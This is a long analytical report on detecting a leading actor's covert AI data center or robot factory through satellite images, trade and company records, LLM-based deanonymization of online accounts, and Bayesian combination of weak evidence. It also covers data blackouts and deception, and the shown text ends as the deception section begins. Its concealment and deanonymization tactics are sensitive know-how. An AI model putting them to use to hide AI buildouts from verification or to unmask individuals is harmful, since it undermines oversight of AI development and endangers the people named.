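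A second test went in the other direction, starting with known people and looking for their anonymous accounts. A trailing actor with a list of robotics engineers who had recently changed jobs would want to do this. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A language model summarized every profile and account, and for each profile a search program picked the 100 accounts with the most similar summaries. Another model chose the likeliest of these, or none, and a stronger model checked the chosen account against the LinkedIn profile and rated its confidence in the match. When the researchers set the confidence cutoff so that 99% of the accepted matches were right, they found 45% of the accounts. An older method, which compared fixed attributes such as city and employer, found 0.1%.

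Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most, because someone who links to their own LinkedIn profile isn't trying to be anonymous. They also tried the harder task of identifying scientists from interview transcripts that the publisher had partly anonymized. They identified 9 out of 33, but had to judge for themselves whether the matches were right.

People who write more online are much easier to identify. In one test, the researchers split the posts of people who discuss films on Reddit into two profiles per person and tried to match them. With the method set so that 90% of its proposed matches were correct, they matched 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Staff who have been told to keep quiet will be more like the first group.

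Every person in the LinkedIn test had a matching Hacker News account. If most of the engineers on a trailing actor's list have no anonymous account, a larger share of the matches will be wrong. In the first test, the agent gave a wrong name about 7% of the time. Searching 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000 and, at that error rate, attach the wrong name to about 740 of them. In a country that punishes leaks, publishing the matches could seriously harm the people named, whether or not the matches are correct.

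### Agents that do the whole search

An AI agent can carry out these steps in sequence. It can read a permit, look up the company that applied, find the company's job advertisements and decide what to search for next. BrowseComp tests this skill with questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. OpenRouter, which offers access to many models, reports that the best combination of model and search tool it tried in August 2026 answered 89% correctly, using Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of searching. Newer models are probably better, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes the model of that name as state of the art at browsing.

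Every BrowseComp question has an answer, but a hidden factory may not exist. If it doesn't, an agent that always returns an answer would wrongly identify an ordinary site, such as the most suspicious car-parts plant it could find, as the factory.

Agents also make more mistakes in long reports than in short answers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test on 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, a search company. The best system scored 68% for factual accuracy and 65% for citation quality. The paper distinguishes citations to sources that don't exist from citations to real sources that don't support the claim. The second kind is more dangerous for an analyst because the link works, so a quick check won't reveal the problem.

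Errors arise partly because several agents usually share the work. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this to a game of telephone, in which facts and citations can change each time one agent passes them to another. They checked each agent's output against the material it had received, which shows where an error began. The coordinating agent's errors were mostly in citations, so someone investigating a site with such a system should open every document behind its main conclusion. For Leshan, that would have meant opening perhaps a dozen documents, which is manageable for one site but not for 9,000 candidates.

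None of these tests measures whether an agent can find or identify a facility that its owner is hiding. Researchers could build one from old cases. They might give an agent the coordinates of the Leshan base, block everything written after the Middlebury team published, and ask what the new building is for. They would also have to include many ordinary industrial sites to learn how often the agent wrongly reports a secret programme.

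### When silence is evidence

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, read some recent foreign scientific journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from them, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He inferred that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon, and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to start building one. A biography at the Nuclear Museum also dates the letter to 1942.

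Flyorov could draw this conclusion because he knew what the journals should have contained. Two years earlier he had co-discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, so he could tell that an active subject had gone quiet. Other possible explanations, such as physicists leaving for other war work, would have reduced publication in many subjects, not just one. He could not tell from the missing papers where the project was or how far it had got.

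A gap in a map can also reveal a location. In 2018, reporters were looking for the camps in Xinjiang where China was detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims. They noticed that the Chinese mapping service Baidu showed blank grey squares over a known camp at one zoom level. BuzzFeed News' *Blanked-Out Spots on China's Maps Helped Us Uncover Xinjiang's Camps* (2020) describes how they used such squares to search for other camps. They first checked six known camps and found blank squares at five; the sixth had reportedly closed.

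Xinjiang had five million blank squares. They covered military bases, prisons and power plants, but also mines and some ordinary businesses. The reporters reasoned that a camp needs roads, staff, water and electricity, so they kept only the squares near towns and major roads, which left about 50,000. They looked through 10,000 of these in satellite images from other suppliers, learned what the camps looked like and where they tended to be, and used this to search the rest of the region. They identified 428 sites that looked like prisons or detention centers, and believed that 315 were in use for the current detention programme.

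A blank square was weak evidence of a camp, and the reporters spent nearly all their effort checking what was underneath. The squares were useful because Baidu had hidden only some places, and other companies still sold images of them. If Baidu had blanked the whole region, the reporters would have learned nothing from the squares. The absence of a blank square didn't rule out a camp either, since Baidu did not use them in city centers.

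The same reasoning applies to a hidden buildout. Suppose a company has advertised 200 robotics jobs a year for five years and then advertises none, while its staff keep moving to the same small town. That would be worth investigating, and language models could watch for such changes at thousands of companies at once. But this wouldn't work for a new company with no history of advertising. A leader that knows about Flyorov can also keep up a normal flow of papers and advertisements, real or machine-written.

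If AI researchers stop publishing, that is weaker evidence of a secret project than it was when physicists stopped in 1942, because AI companies already keep many results from competitors. When a search for permits, photographs and complaints finds nothing, a hidden site becomes less likely, but how much less depends on how likely the search was to find such a site if it existed.

### Projects with few people

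Cleanview, the Middlebury team and the BuzzFeed reporters all relied on somebody who was careless, uninformed or not trying to hide. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects open sources to help mainly in catching people who break rules without much secrecy, for example by publishing their results. For covert projects, Scher relies more on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

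Research is the easiest part to keep secret. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the technical innovations behind two well-known AI models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. As AI systems take over more of the research, even fewer people need to know about it. Unlike human researchers, AI systems can be copied freely and don't leave traces such as LinkedIn profiles or changes of address.

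The chance that someone reveals a project depends heavily on how many people work on it. As a rough calculation, suppose each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person does so within a year is then 63% with 1,000 people and about 10% with 100.

The leader in the running case has to build a factory and a 150 MW data center, and will need a large construction crew until robots can do that work. Builders post photographs, and people living near the site complain about dust. But the builders don't have to know what the building is for, and the few people who do know can be people who never post anything. Online traces are therefore more likely to reveal the site than its purpose, unless someone has written the purpose into a purchase order, as happened at Leshan.

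## Combining weak evidence from many sources

Satellite images, trade records and online traces each miss a great deal, but the leader has to avoid detection by all of them. Several weak sources together can therefore work better than one good source, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason.

### Five poor searches

Suppose a trailing actor looks for the leader's site in five ways, using satellite images, ship records, company records, permits and job advertisements. Each search has a 30% chance of detecting the site. (This percentage and the others in the worked examples are illustrations, not measurements.) If the searches are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely, all five miss the site 17% of the time, because 0.7 multiplied by itself five times is 0.17. At least one search then detects the site 83% of the time, which is slightly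 better than a single search with an 80% detection rate. In general:

Chance that at least one search detects the site = 1 − (chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses × … )

If the leader cuts each search's chance of detection from 30% to 10%, the combined chance falls from 83% to 41%, but it has to improve its concealment in all five areas at once. If it defeats one search completely and ignores the other four, the combined chance falls only to 76%.

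Combining searches also combines their false alarms. If each search wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, 23% of innocent sites will get at least one flag. An analyst could require two or three flags before taking a site seriously:

| Flags required | Chance of detecting the site, at 30% per search | The same, at 10% per search | Innocent sites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 83% | 41% | 23% |
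| At least two | 47% | 8% | 2% |
| At least three | 16% | 1% | 0.1% |

Requiring two flags removes nine tenths of the false alarms, but a careful leader then escapes detection 92% of the time. Treating a single flag as a reason to look closer makes more sense.

These figures all assume that the searches succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that the leader's disguise has an even chance of working. If it works, each search has a 5% chance of detecting the site, and if it fails, each has a 55% chance. Each search still succeeds 30% of the time on average, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 83% to about 60%, because the searches tend to fail together.

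A single countermeasure could defeat several sources of evidence at once. Scher and Thiergart note that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a state might be able to use such reactors to power a hidden data center. That would defeat a search of utility records, a search along power lines and a count of gas turbines. It would not defeat thermal imaging, because a reactor gives off roughly twice as much waste heat as it produces electricity.

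### What a single finding is worth

Some findings are much better evidence than others, but a count of flags doesn't reflect this. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a finding is if the hidden project exists than if it does not.

Imagine that an analyst puts the chance that a supposed car-parts plant is the leader's hidden site at 5%. Three reports then arrive:

| Report | Chance of it at the hidden site | Chance of it at an ordinary plant | Likelihood ratio |
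|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper article about an oversized substation | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| A worker's forum post about robot hands | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| A resident's complaint about guarded lorries at night | 10% | 2% | 5 |

To combine them, the analyst converts the starting chance into odds and multiplies:

Odds after the reports = odds before × first ratio × second ratio × third ratio

A chance of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The three ratios multiply to 60, so the new odds are 60 to 19, or a chance of about 76%. The complaint alone, the strongest of the three, would have raised the chance to only 21%.

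The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent, and they may not be. One person may have made up a story about the plant that the newspaper, the forum user and the resident all repeated. The analyst would then have one report instead of three, and if only the strongest counts, the chance is 21%. Even that may be too high, because a leader could spread such stories about innocent plants to waste its rivals' time.

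Findings can also share an innocent cause. A parts maker that is openly moving into robotics might need a larger substation and hire people who know about robot hands. If the analyst already knows about the substation, the forum post has a likelihood ratio of less than 3.

An analyst usually can't tell whether reports share a source, and even a small chance that they do greatly weakens the evidence. Three independent reports like these would all turn up at only one ordinary plant in 5,000. A single planted story, if it is as common as the complaint, would turn up at one in 50 and produce all three reports. So if the plant is ordinary, the three reports probably share a source. If the analyst initially saw a one in ten chance of a common source, the reports justify about a 33% chance that the plant is not ordinary, compared with 76% if they were known to be independent.

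Noise also weakens evidence, even when nobody is trying to fool the analyst. Suppose a certain kind of post by workers appears for 20% of hidden sites and 1% of innocent ones, making it 20 times as likely for a hidden site. If similar AI-written junk then starts appearing for one in ten sites, whether hidden or innocent, that ratio falls to about 2.6. Mulligan expects AI to produce a large amount of such noise and concludes that human spies and informants will become more important. For a trailing actor without spies, the noise makes evidence that is hard to produce by typing, such as a satellite image, more valuable.

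### Testing for independence

C4ADS (2026), a research organization in Washington, combined government records, trade data and company records to study how restricted Nvidia chips reach China. It identified 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found chips bundled into multimillion-dollar contracts, mostly for buyers with ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Combining the records is useful because customs entries document shipments and company registers help show who is behind them.

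The 50 shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. At $50,000 per H100, the price in the front-company order that The Information reported, this sum would buy fewer than 300 chips. Combining public records can therefore produce detailed evidence about small shipments but still miss most of the trade.

The same work shows how easily analysts could count evidence twice. C4ADS cites Bloomberg and The New York Times for the claim that Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, is the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's figure for Megaspeed's missing chips also relies on Bloomberg. An analyst who treated all four organizations as independent sources would count some of the same reporting more than once. C4ADS adds its own evidence about Megaspeed's owners, who may have ties to China, but this evidence is about who controls the company, not how many chips it diverted.

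The most direct way to test whether reports are independent is to trace each one back to whoever first made the observation. Language models can help by comparing the wording, dates and photographs of thousands of reports. Shared mistakes are especially useful for detecting copying. If two reports give the same wrong street number for a site, one probably copied the other, because two people who had each visited the site would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

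Analysts can also ask what the leader would have to do to fake or suppress both pieces of evidence. The Federation of American Scientists describes satellite images as an additional, independent source of information for checking published lists of data centers, which vary in accuracy. To fool an analyst who checks both, the leader would have to add a false entry to the list and also put up a building or tamper with the image. But an analyst who checks images of only the listed sites will miss any site the list omits.

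A more quantitative test uses a set of sites that the analyst already knows about from another source. Suppose an image search misses 40% of these sites and a permit search misses 50%. If the searches are independent, together they should miss about 20%. If together they miss 35%, the searches tend to miss the same sites, and combining them finds 65% of sites instead of 80%. The analyst could run this test on ordinary data centers today, but it would probably overstate independence for hidden ones, because a builder hiding a site will try to evade both searches.

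Two independent searches can be used to estimate how many sites both have missed. Ecologists count the fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. For example, images might reveal 60 data centers and permits 50, with 30 on both lists. The images then show 30 of the 50 permit sites, or 60%. If they also show 60% of all data centers, there are about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 80, so about 20 are missing from both. If the same sites tend to escape both searches, as hidden ones would, the number missed is higher than this estimate.

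Running more AI agents does not add independent sources, since ten agents that read the same forged contract are all likely to repeat its false claims.

When an analyst can't establish that the reports are independent, they can at least leave out one at a time to see how much the estimate depends on each. In the car-parts example, the chance drops from 76% to 39% without the complaint, to 44% without the article about the substation, and to 51% without the forum post, so the analyst should check the complaint first.

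### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Suppose a trailing actor thinks there is a 5% chance that the leader has a hidden project, searches for a year and finds nothing suspicious. The search would miss a real project 20% of the time. If there were no project, the search would find nothing suspicious 95% of the time, and innocent activity would look suspicious the other 5%.

Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve a hidden project, and 10 of those would raise no flag. Of the 950 without a project, about 900 would raise no flag. The chance that a leader who raised no flag has a project is therefore 10 in about 910, or roughly 1%.

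If the leader can instead stay unnoticed 80% of the time, 40 of the 50 projects escape notice. A year of searching without finding anything then lowers the trailing actor's estimated chance of a project only from 5% to about 4%.

| Chance that a real project escapes notice | Before the search | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | About 1% |
| 80% | 5% | About 4% |

Searching again a year later may not help, because a disguise that worked last year will probably work this year. If it does, the chance in the first case stays close to 1%. If the two searches were independent, finding nothing twice would lower the chance from the original 5% to about 0.2%.

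Larger sites are harder to hide, so finding nothing is stronger evidence against a project with millions of chips than against the data center in the running case.

If rivals believe that a leader deceives well, a leader with nothing to hide cannot reassure them by leaving no trace, because they would expect the same if it were cheating. An AI lead may be enough to create this belief. The better the leader's AI gets, the less its rivals can infer from a search that finds nothing, whether or not the leader is using the AI to hide anything.

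The leader would have to offer evidence that it could not easily fake, such as access for inspectors. If inspectors would uncover a real project 90% of the time, even against a skilled deceiver, then finding nothing would cut the remaining 4% chance of a project to less than half a percent.

### What an agreement would add

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes what two governments could find if they allowed mutual inspections. In this scenario, which the group recommends but does not predict, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them to data centers that both sides can audit, as Scott Alexander, a contributor to the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

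Alexander says new chips would be easier to control than existing ones because so few companies design or make them. The governments would tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors and inspectors to check. To find existing chips, investigators would start with the giant data centers, which are hard to hide, and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The group estimates that this would locate about 98.5% of existing chips.

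Outsiders are much further behind. Epoch AI has matched about 78% of frontier AI chips to an owner and mapped less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. These are actual results, whereas the 98.5% is a forecast about an unsigned deal.

The size of the untraced remainder is also unclear, because Alexander applies the 98.5% both to all existing chips and to China's chips alone. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was roughly a third of China's computing capacity at the end of 2025, so China had about two million, or around a tenth of the world's total. At that share, 1.5% of the world's chips would equal about 15% of China's.

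The scenario gives the covert project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. That is toward the low end of the group's estimate that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of world capacity. The group thinks someone would very probably detect a project of that size after it had begun, but is less sure of this than of its other conclusions about covert projects. Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A* that the scenario's authors had different intuitions about the subject.

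The group can tolerate half a million hidden chips partly because it expects a project using them to be slow. Larsen's best guess is that AI systems improving one another would progress about six times more slowly with a tenth of the computing capacity. In the scenario, AI research and development done in the open uses around 100 million H100-equivalents, 200 times what the covert project has. If Larsen's estimate is extended that far, the covert project would be about 60 times slower. Alexander reports that, by the group's calculation, even a project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

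Covert conversion is more worrying, because the leader already has the better AI and does not need to develop one on hidden chips. The 100,000 H100-equivalents used for conversion would be one thirtieth of the 1.5% that might go untraced in 2029.

### Inputs that outsiders lack

The agreement would do better than outside analysts mainly because it would open records and buildings that they cannot get into. Better AI would not give a trailing actor this access:

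| Question | What outsiders can use | What an agreement could add |
|---|---|---|
| Who bought the chips? | Company revenue and analysts' estimates of each customer's share | Customer records that auditors check |
| What is inside a building? | Satellite images, permits and workers' photographs | Inspections |
| Could there be hidden rooms? | Images taken during construction | Checks of the building's design |
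| Who supplied the equipment? | Suppliers' public statements and some customs records | Suppliers' private documents |
| What do the staff know? | Online posts and leaks | Interviews by international inspectors |

Baker and colleagues take the idea of checking building designs from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does this at nuclear sites. They expect satellite images and open-source information to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. In the car-parts example, reports that raise a plant's chance from 5% to 33% are too weak to justify an accusation but strong enough to decide where to send an inspector. A trailing actor that cannot send inspectors has to keep collecting weak evidence, which the leader can weaken further.

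Inspectors still have to know where to go. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding hidden computing capacity the part of verification most likely to become impossible as an agreement's size limit gets lower. If the search fails, they write, the agreement covers only the capacity that its members choose to show.

But a search can discourage cheating without being certain to succeed. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, is high enough. For example, if the leader would lose ten times as much by getting caught as it hopes to gain by cheating, a detection chance of about 10% should be enough to deter it. Together, the five weak searches would exceed that even after the leader had cut each one's chance of detection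 to 10%. Without an agreement, however, the leader may have broken no promise and may lose much less by getting caught.

The scenario deals with factories separately, because counting chips would not expose them. Alexander describes the countries restricting AI-assisted economic growth to special zones that all of them monitor, because a small difference in growth could otherwise become dangerous. If two economies started out equal and one grew by 150% a year while the other grew by 100%, the first would be about nine times as large after ten years.

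Such zones would make the robot factory in the running example much easier to judge, because anyone who identified it outside a zone would have found a violation, whatever its owner planned to use it for.

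## How a leader can cut off the data

Without inspectors, a trailing actor depends on data that others choose to sell or publish. Many of these suppliers answer to a government that might be the leader. Planet and Vantor, which sell much of the world's commercial satellite imagery, are American companies. China controls the coastal receivers, customs office and company registers that supply data on its economy. The second premise, that trailing actors can obtain the data, fails wherever the leader can cut off a source that has no substitute.

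### Ukraine, March 2025

In March 2025 President Trump paused American intelligence and military aid to Ukraine. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency then suspended Ukraine's access to its main portal for commercial satellite images that the US government has bought, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025). Satellite companies could still photograph Ukraine. Maxar (2025), now called Vantor, said that Ukraine was not its direct customer and that another customer's decision had caused any disruption. Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025) reports that access began to return on 12 March, a day after talks that ended the pause in military aid.

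The suspension was short, but it required no new law and no change at the satellite company. A country that receives images as a favour can lose them as soon as the giver changes its mind. Having its own contract is safer, though the supplier's government may still pressure the supplier.

### The image blackout of 2026

The United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran at the end of February 2026. Within days, American companies started restricting access to satellite images of the region, and the European Union later delayed the release of some of its free images. Most of the dates below come from the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) and Williams's *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* (2026), an analysis for the investigative group Bellingcat.

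| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Planet holds back new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for four days | Planet |
| 11 March | The hold grows to 14 days and covers all of Iran and nearby allied bases | Planet, after talks with experts inside and outside government |
| 28 March | The EU delays free images of Gaza, parts of Israel and the West Bank, and the eastern Mediterranean by 24 hours | EU member states, without announcing it |
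| 4 April | Planet withholds images indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March | Planet, at the US government's request |
| 15 July | The EU delays free images of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours | EU member states, at the US government's request |

No one formally ordered the American companies to withhold images. Every American operator of imaging satellites needs a federal licence, which lets the government block images on national security grounds, a power called shutter control. According to CJR, the government has never formally used it. Planet told customers in April that Washington had asked all satellite image providers to withhold images voluntarily, whereas Vantor told CJR that it had received no explicit request and was following its own long-standing policy. The lack of a formal order may matter little in practice. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict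 Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarizes an article in which the analyst Ollie Ballinger argues that the US government's requests carry weight because it is these companies' largest customer.

It is less clear when the blackout ended. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in early July that Planet was restoring its images of the region, including the withheld archive. But American attacks on Iran resumed on 7 July, and in late November Militarnyi described access to Planet's images as only partly restored. Apollo Mapping, which resells images from several suppliers, told customers in October that the zones where it could not deliver sharp images had been in place for about six months and had recently shrunk a great deal. Its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* adds that a few of these zones were in Europe and North America.

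The restrictions mainly cut off journalists, researchers and aid groups, though Planet offered to release images to them case by case. Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, told investors in June that the company's core customers still got images of the region "straight away" and that the hold was really about publication, according to Alta Grove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026). Marshall had a reason to reassure investors, but his claim fits the other evidence, since defence and intelligence customers provide most of Planet's revenue.

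### What a blackout would do to a search for a factory

Delays of a day or two weeks hardly matter to a search that takes months. The delay in European images kept reporters from promptly confirming that Israeli forces had demolished homes in Hebron, but the leader's factory in the running case will still be there a day later. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that a two-week delay is enough to keep an enemy from using images to aim missiles, and he doubted that an indefinite hold adds anything. But an indefinite hold would help someone build a factory unseen.

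Planet's hold also covered images it had already taken, which analysts need to reconstruct how a site was built. If a supplier later reopens its archive, as Planet did, analysts can recover this evidence, but the warning comes months late. Otherwise, they have only the copies that somebody downloaded before the hold.

A leader could also buy up the images. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. This would be far more expensive today because hundreds of commercial satellites are in orbit, under the jurisdiction of several governments.

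These cases all concern war zones, but a hidden buildout would probably be on the leader's own territory in peacetime. An American government could not easily cite danger to its troops to justify withholding pictures of a county in Nevada. The rules for shutter control, revised in 2020, also limit restrictions to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". A zone that small around a secret factory would show everyone where to look. The leader would need either a large zone with a believable excuse or a request to the companies that stayed secret.

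### Other people's satellites

Breaking Defense (2026) notes that the US government has no say over what foreign satellite companies release. SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* reports that when the American companies cut back, energy traders, insurers, shipping firms and news organizations turned to European suppliers. Others bought images through resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. Kevin O'Connell, who used to run the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. China's Jilin-1 network alone has more than 100 satellites, according to Chomsky.

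Even images published by a party to the war were useful. Iran released satellite pictures of damage at American bases, and The Washington Post compared them with older Planet images and coarser European ones, which suggested that the Iranian pictures were genuine. The reporters counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged. They also searched older Planet pictures and found ten damaged structures that were missing from Iran's images. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that newer Planet images would have allowed more precision and full confidence.

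The free European satellites, Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2, are the most important substitute for anyone with little money. Sentinel-1 uses radar, and Sentinel-2 takes ordinary pictures with pixels ten metres wide. Pixels that size were small enough to show the outline of the Ajman data center during construction, but a fan on a cooling tower is smaller than one pixel. An analyst could notice a building site in free images but would need sharper ones to identify it.

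Free images also depend on governments. American officials asked the EU on 26 May to delay images of the Gulf, and the EU agreed in a decision dated 13 July, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). Two weeks later the EU declared the published decision void, but satellite data show that the delay continued. The EU granted this 24-hour delay to an ally during a war. It might not agree to hide a buildout that threatened its own position, especially since a spokesperson told Williams that all member states must agree to such restrictions.

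### Ship, customs and company records

Ship positions in Chinese waters became harder to get abroad without any ship switching off its transponder. In November 2021, the data that foreign companies received from receivers on the Chinese coast fell by about 90%, around the time a new Chinese law on personal data took effect. The law did not mention ship positions, but Chinese data suppliers seem to have stopped selling them abroad to be safe. Satellites could still pick up the broadcasts, but they do this poorly in crowded waters because a satellite receives overlapping signals from thousands of ships, whereas a receiver on shore picks up only those nearby. The data therefore became worst near busy ports, where an analyst would most want to see which ship had docked with a transformer on board.

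Satellite radar can fill some of this gap. A neighbouring country can also put receivers on its own coast or ships. These receivers don't need China's permission, but they cover only the waters within range.

Russia stopped publishing detailed customs statistics in April 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine brought sanctions. It later resumed publishing, but only broad totals that do not show how much of each product came from each country. Its trading partners kept publishing their own figures, and some data companies went on selling records of individual Russian shipments. Partners' figures are a weaker substitute if those partners are friendly with the leader.

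Company records are the hardest of these to replace, because no foreign government keeps a second copy. In 2022 and 2023, several Chinese database companies limited what users abroad could see, including who owns a Chinese company. A large academic database also restricted access to some of its papers and theses. The Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing acted partly because American think tanks had used such sources to study the Chinese military. Researchers can keep old copies and ask people inside China to look things up, but old copies don't include a front company that the leader registered last month, and people inside China may take a serious legal risk by helping.

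Closing one source does little by itself. In the earlier example of five independent searches, at least one detects the site 83% of the time. If the leader shuts down two of them, the chance of detection falls to 66%, and if it shuts down four, to 30%. But analysts also check the sources against one another. Without company records, an analyst who notices a large new building may never learn who owns it.

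### An American leader and a Chinese one

The United States has the most influence over images and publishes a good deal of paperwork. In China it is the other way round.

| Source | If the leader is American | If the leader is Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial images | Washington can press Planet and Vantor; European and Chinese suppliers remain | American and European companies can keep selling images of China |
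| Free public images | The EU may delay them at Washington's request | No known delay over China |
| Ship positions | Mostly available | Poor near the coast, except by satellite |
| Customs records | Data firms sell records of imports by sea | Mainly totals; trading partners' figures remain |
| Permits and company records | Mostly open, though a government project can be exempt | China can limit foreign access at any time |

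Gaps in American import records would help the leader in the running case. The records cover only cargo that arrives by ship, and the leader's chips would probably come by air. An importer can also ask the customs service to keep its name out of the published data. Observers would then have to rely more on permits and local news. A Chinese leader could keep most of its paperwork from the public but would still have to build in view of American and European satellites. A trailing actor would probably find the Chinese site easier to notice and the American site easier to identify.

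An American leader's strongest watchers would be in China, which has its own satellites and no reason to honour a request from Washington. But they might keep what they found to themselves. Europe has its own satellites but also relies on American suppliers.

### States with satellites and groups without them

A large trailing state can remove much of this dependence by buying or building satellite capacity. Sweden signed a contract with Planet for several satellites, which the company valued at about $100 million. The first was in orbit four months later and takes pictures with half-metre pixels. Sweden is also buying radar satellites from the Finnish company Iceye, and the two fleets together should number about ten. Germany has bought exclusive access to dedicated satellite capacity, with the data stored on European computers (Planet, 2026). Both arrangements with Planet give a government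 more control than an ordinary subscription does, but Planet is American, and neither arrangement has been tested by an objection from the US government.

One imaging satellite is enough to check a known site on another continent, but not to search a whole country. *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury*, published in The Space Review, reports that Iran's only high-resolution imaging satellite photographed the Vogtle nuclear power plant in the American state of Georgia.

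A non-governmental group cannot search a country with sharp images either. Airbus charges a few hundred dollars for one. At $300 each, images of the 98 candidates left after both checks in the earlier worked example would cost about $29,000, which a newsroom might be able to afford. Images of the 9,000 candidates left after the first check would cost $2.7 million. Such a group would have to screen with free images first and buy sharp ones only for the last candidates. Planet also cut off this kind of customer first in 2026. A small state may be no richer, but it can ask an ally for images, as Ukraine did, and accept the risk.

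Buyers who order a new image of a place also reveal their interest in it to the supplier. If the supplier answers to the leader, the leader may learn which of its sites are under suspicion.

### When the leader also owns the models

The leader may also control the AI that trailing actors use to analyse the data. American companies already restrict access to their models. OpenAI blocked users in China from its API in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they are based. These rules target a country that the United States regards as a rival, but a leader could block anyone in the same way. The company hosting a model also receives the questions that analysts ask, as an image supplier does.

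An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Once a trailing actor has a copy, the developer can't take it back or see how the actor uses it. The leader can only stop releasing new versions. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of the strongest open-weight models, so an American leader could not cut off the supply of these models alone. A Chinese leader could stop its companies from releasing more, but American models would probably remain available to most of its rivals.

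Losing the best models would do more harm to working out where photographs were taken and running long investigations than to screening satellite images and sorting documents, which need only modest models. A group that uses open models also needs chips to run them. If it rents those chips from an American cloud company, it depends on that company instead of on the developer of a closed model.

### When a closure is itself evidence

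A leader that suddenly shuts off its data may draw attention to what it is hiding. How strongly a closure suggests a hidden project depends on how often leaders close data for other reasons. Suppose that a leader with a hidden project has a 30% chance of closing an important source in a given year, and a leader without one has a 10% chance. A closure is three times as likely if the project exists, so an observer who had put the chance of a hidden project at 5% should raise it to about 14%. That may justify buying more images from another supplier, but not making an accusation.

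The 10% may well be too low. Each closure described above has an explanation unrelated to a secret factory. Planet said it wanted to protect troops and civilians, China's ship data disappeared after a privacy law, and Russia was under sanctions. Some closures protect the weaker side, as when Ukraine agreed with satellite companies in 2024 to limit images of its own territory because Russia might exploit them. Lair guessed that embarrassment about what the images had shown led to the indefinite hold on images of the Middle East. A leader that wants to close a source can wait for a war or pass a privacy law, and the closure will look like these others.

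The area that a data cutoff covers can reveal more than the fact that data was cut off. Baidu's blank squares helped reporters find camps in Xinjiang because each square covered a small place. Planet's hold covered all of Iran and several neighbouring countries, so it revealed almost nothing about any one site there.

Outsiders also have to notice the closure. The EU began delaying its satellite images of Gaza on 28 March, and Bellingcat published its discovery seven months later, on 29 October, even though the images are free and many researchers use them daily. The EU then admitted to restrictive measures but said it does not make such procedures public, according to AFP's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). A simple program that recorded when each image was taken and when it became available could have caught the delay within days. Trailing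 actors could run such programs on every source they use, including customs tables and company registers.

This would catch only changes in what a country publishes. If a country has published no detailed trade records for ten years, it is equally likely to publish none in the eleventh whether or not it has just started a secret factory. A leader that plans ahead could therefore close its records before it has anything to hide, accepting a little suspicion at that point, so that the missing records give its rivals no new warning when it starts to build.

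## How a leader can deceive analysts and their models

A leader that cannot close a source can still try to make it misleading. It can disguise the real facility, build decoys, falsify records and images, or flood observers with plausible false leads. The costs of these methods differ a great deal:

| Method | What it costs the leader | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising the real site | Extra building work and a cover business that has to look busy | A sensor or record shows something the disguise doesn't cover |
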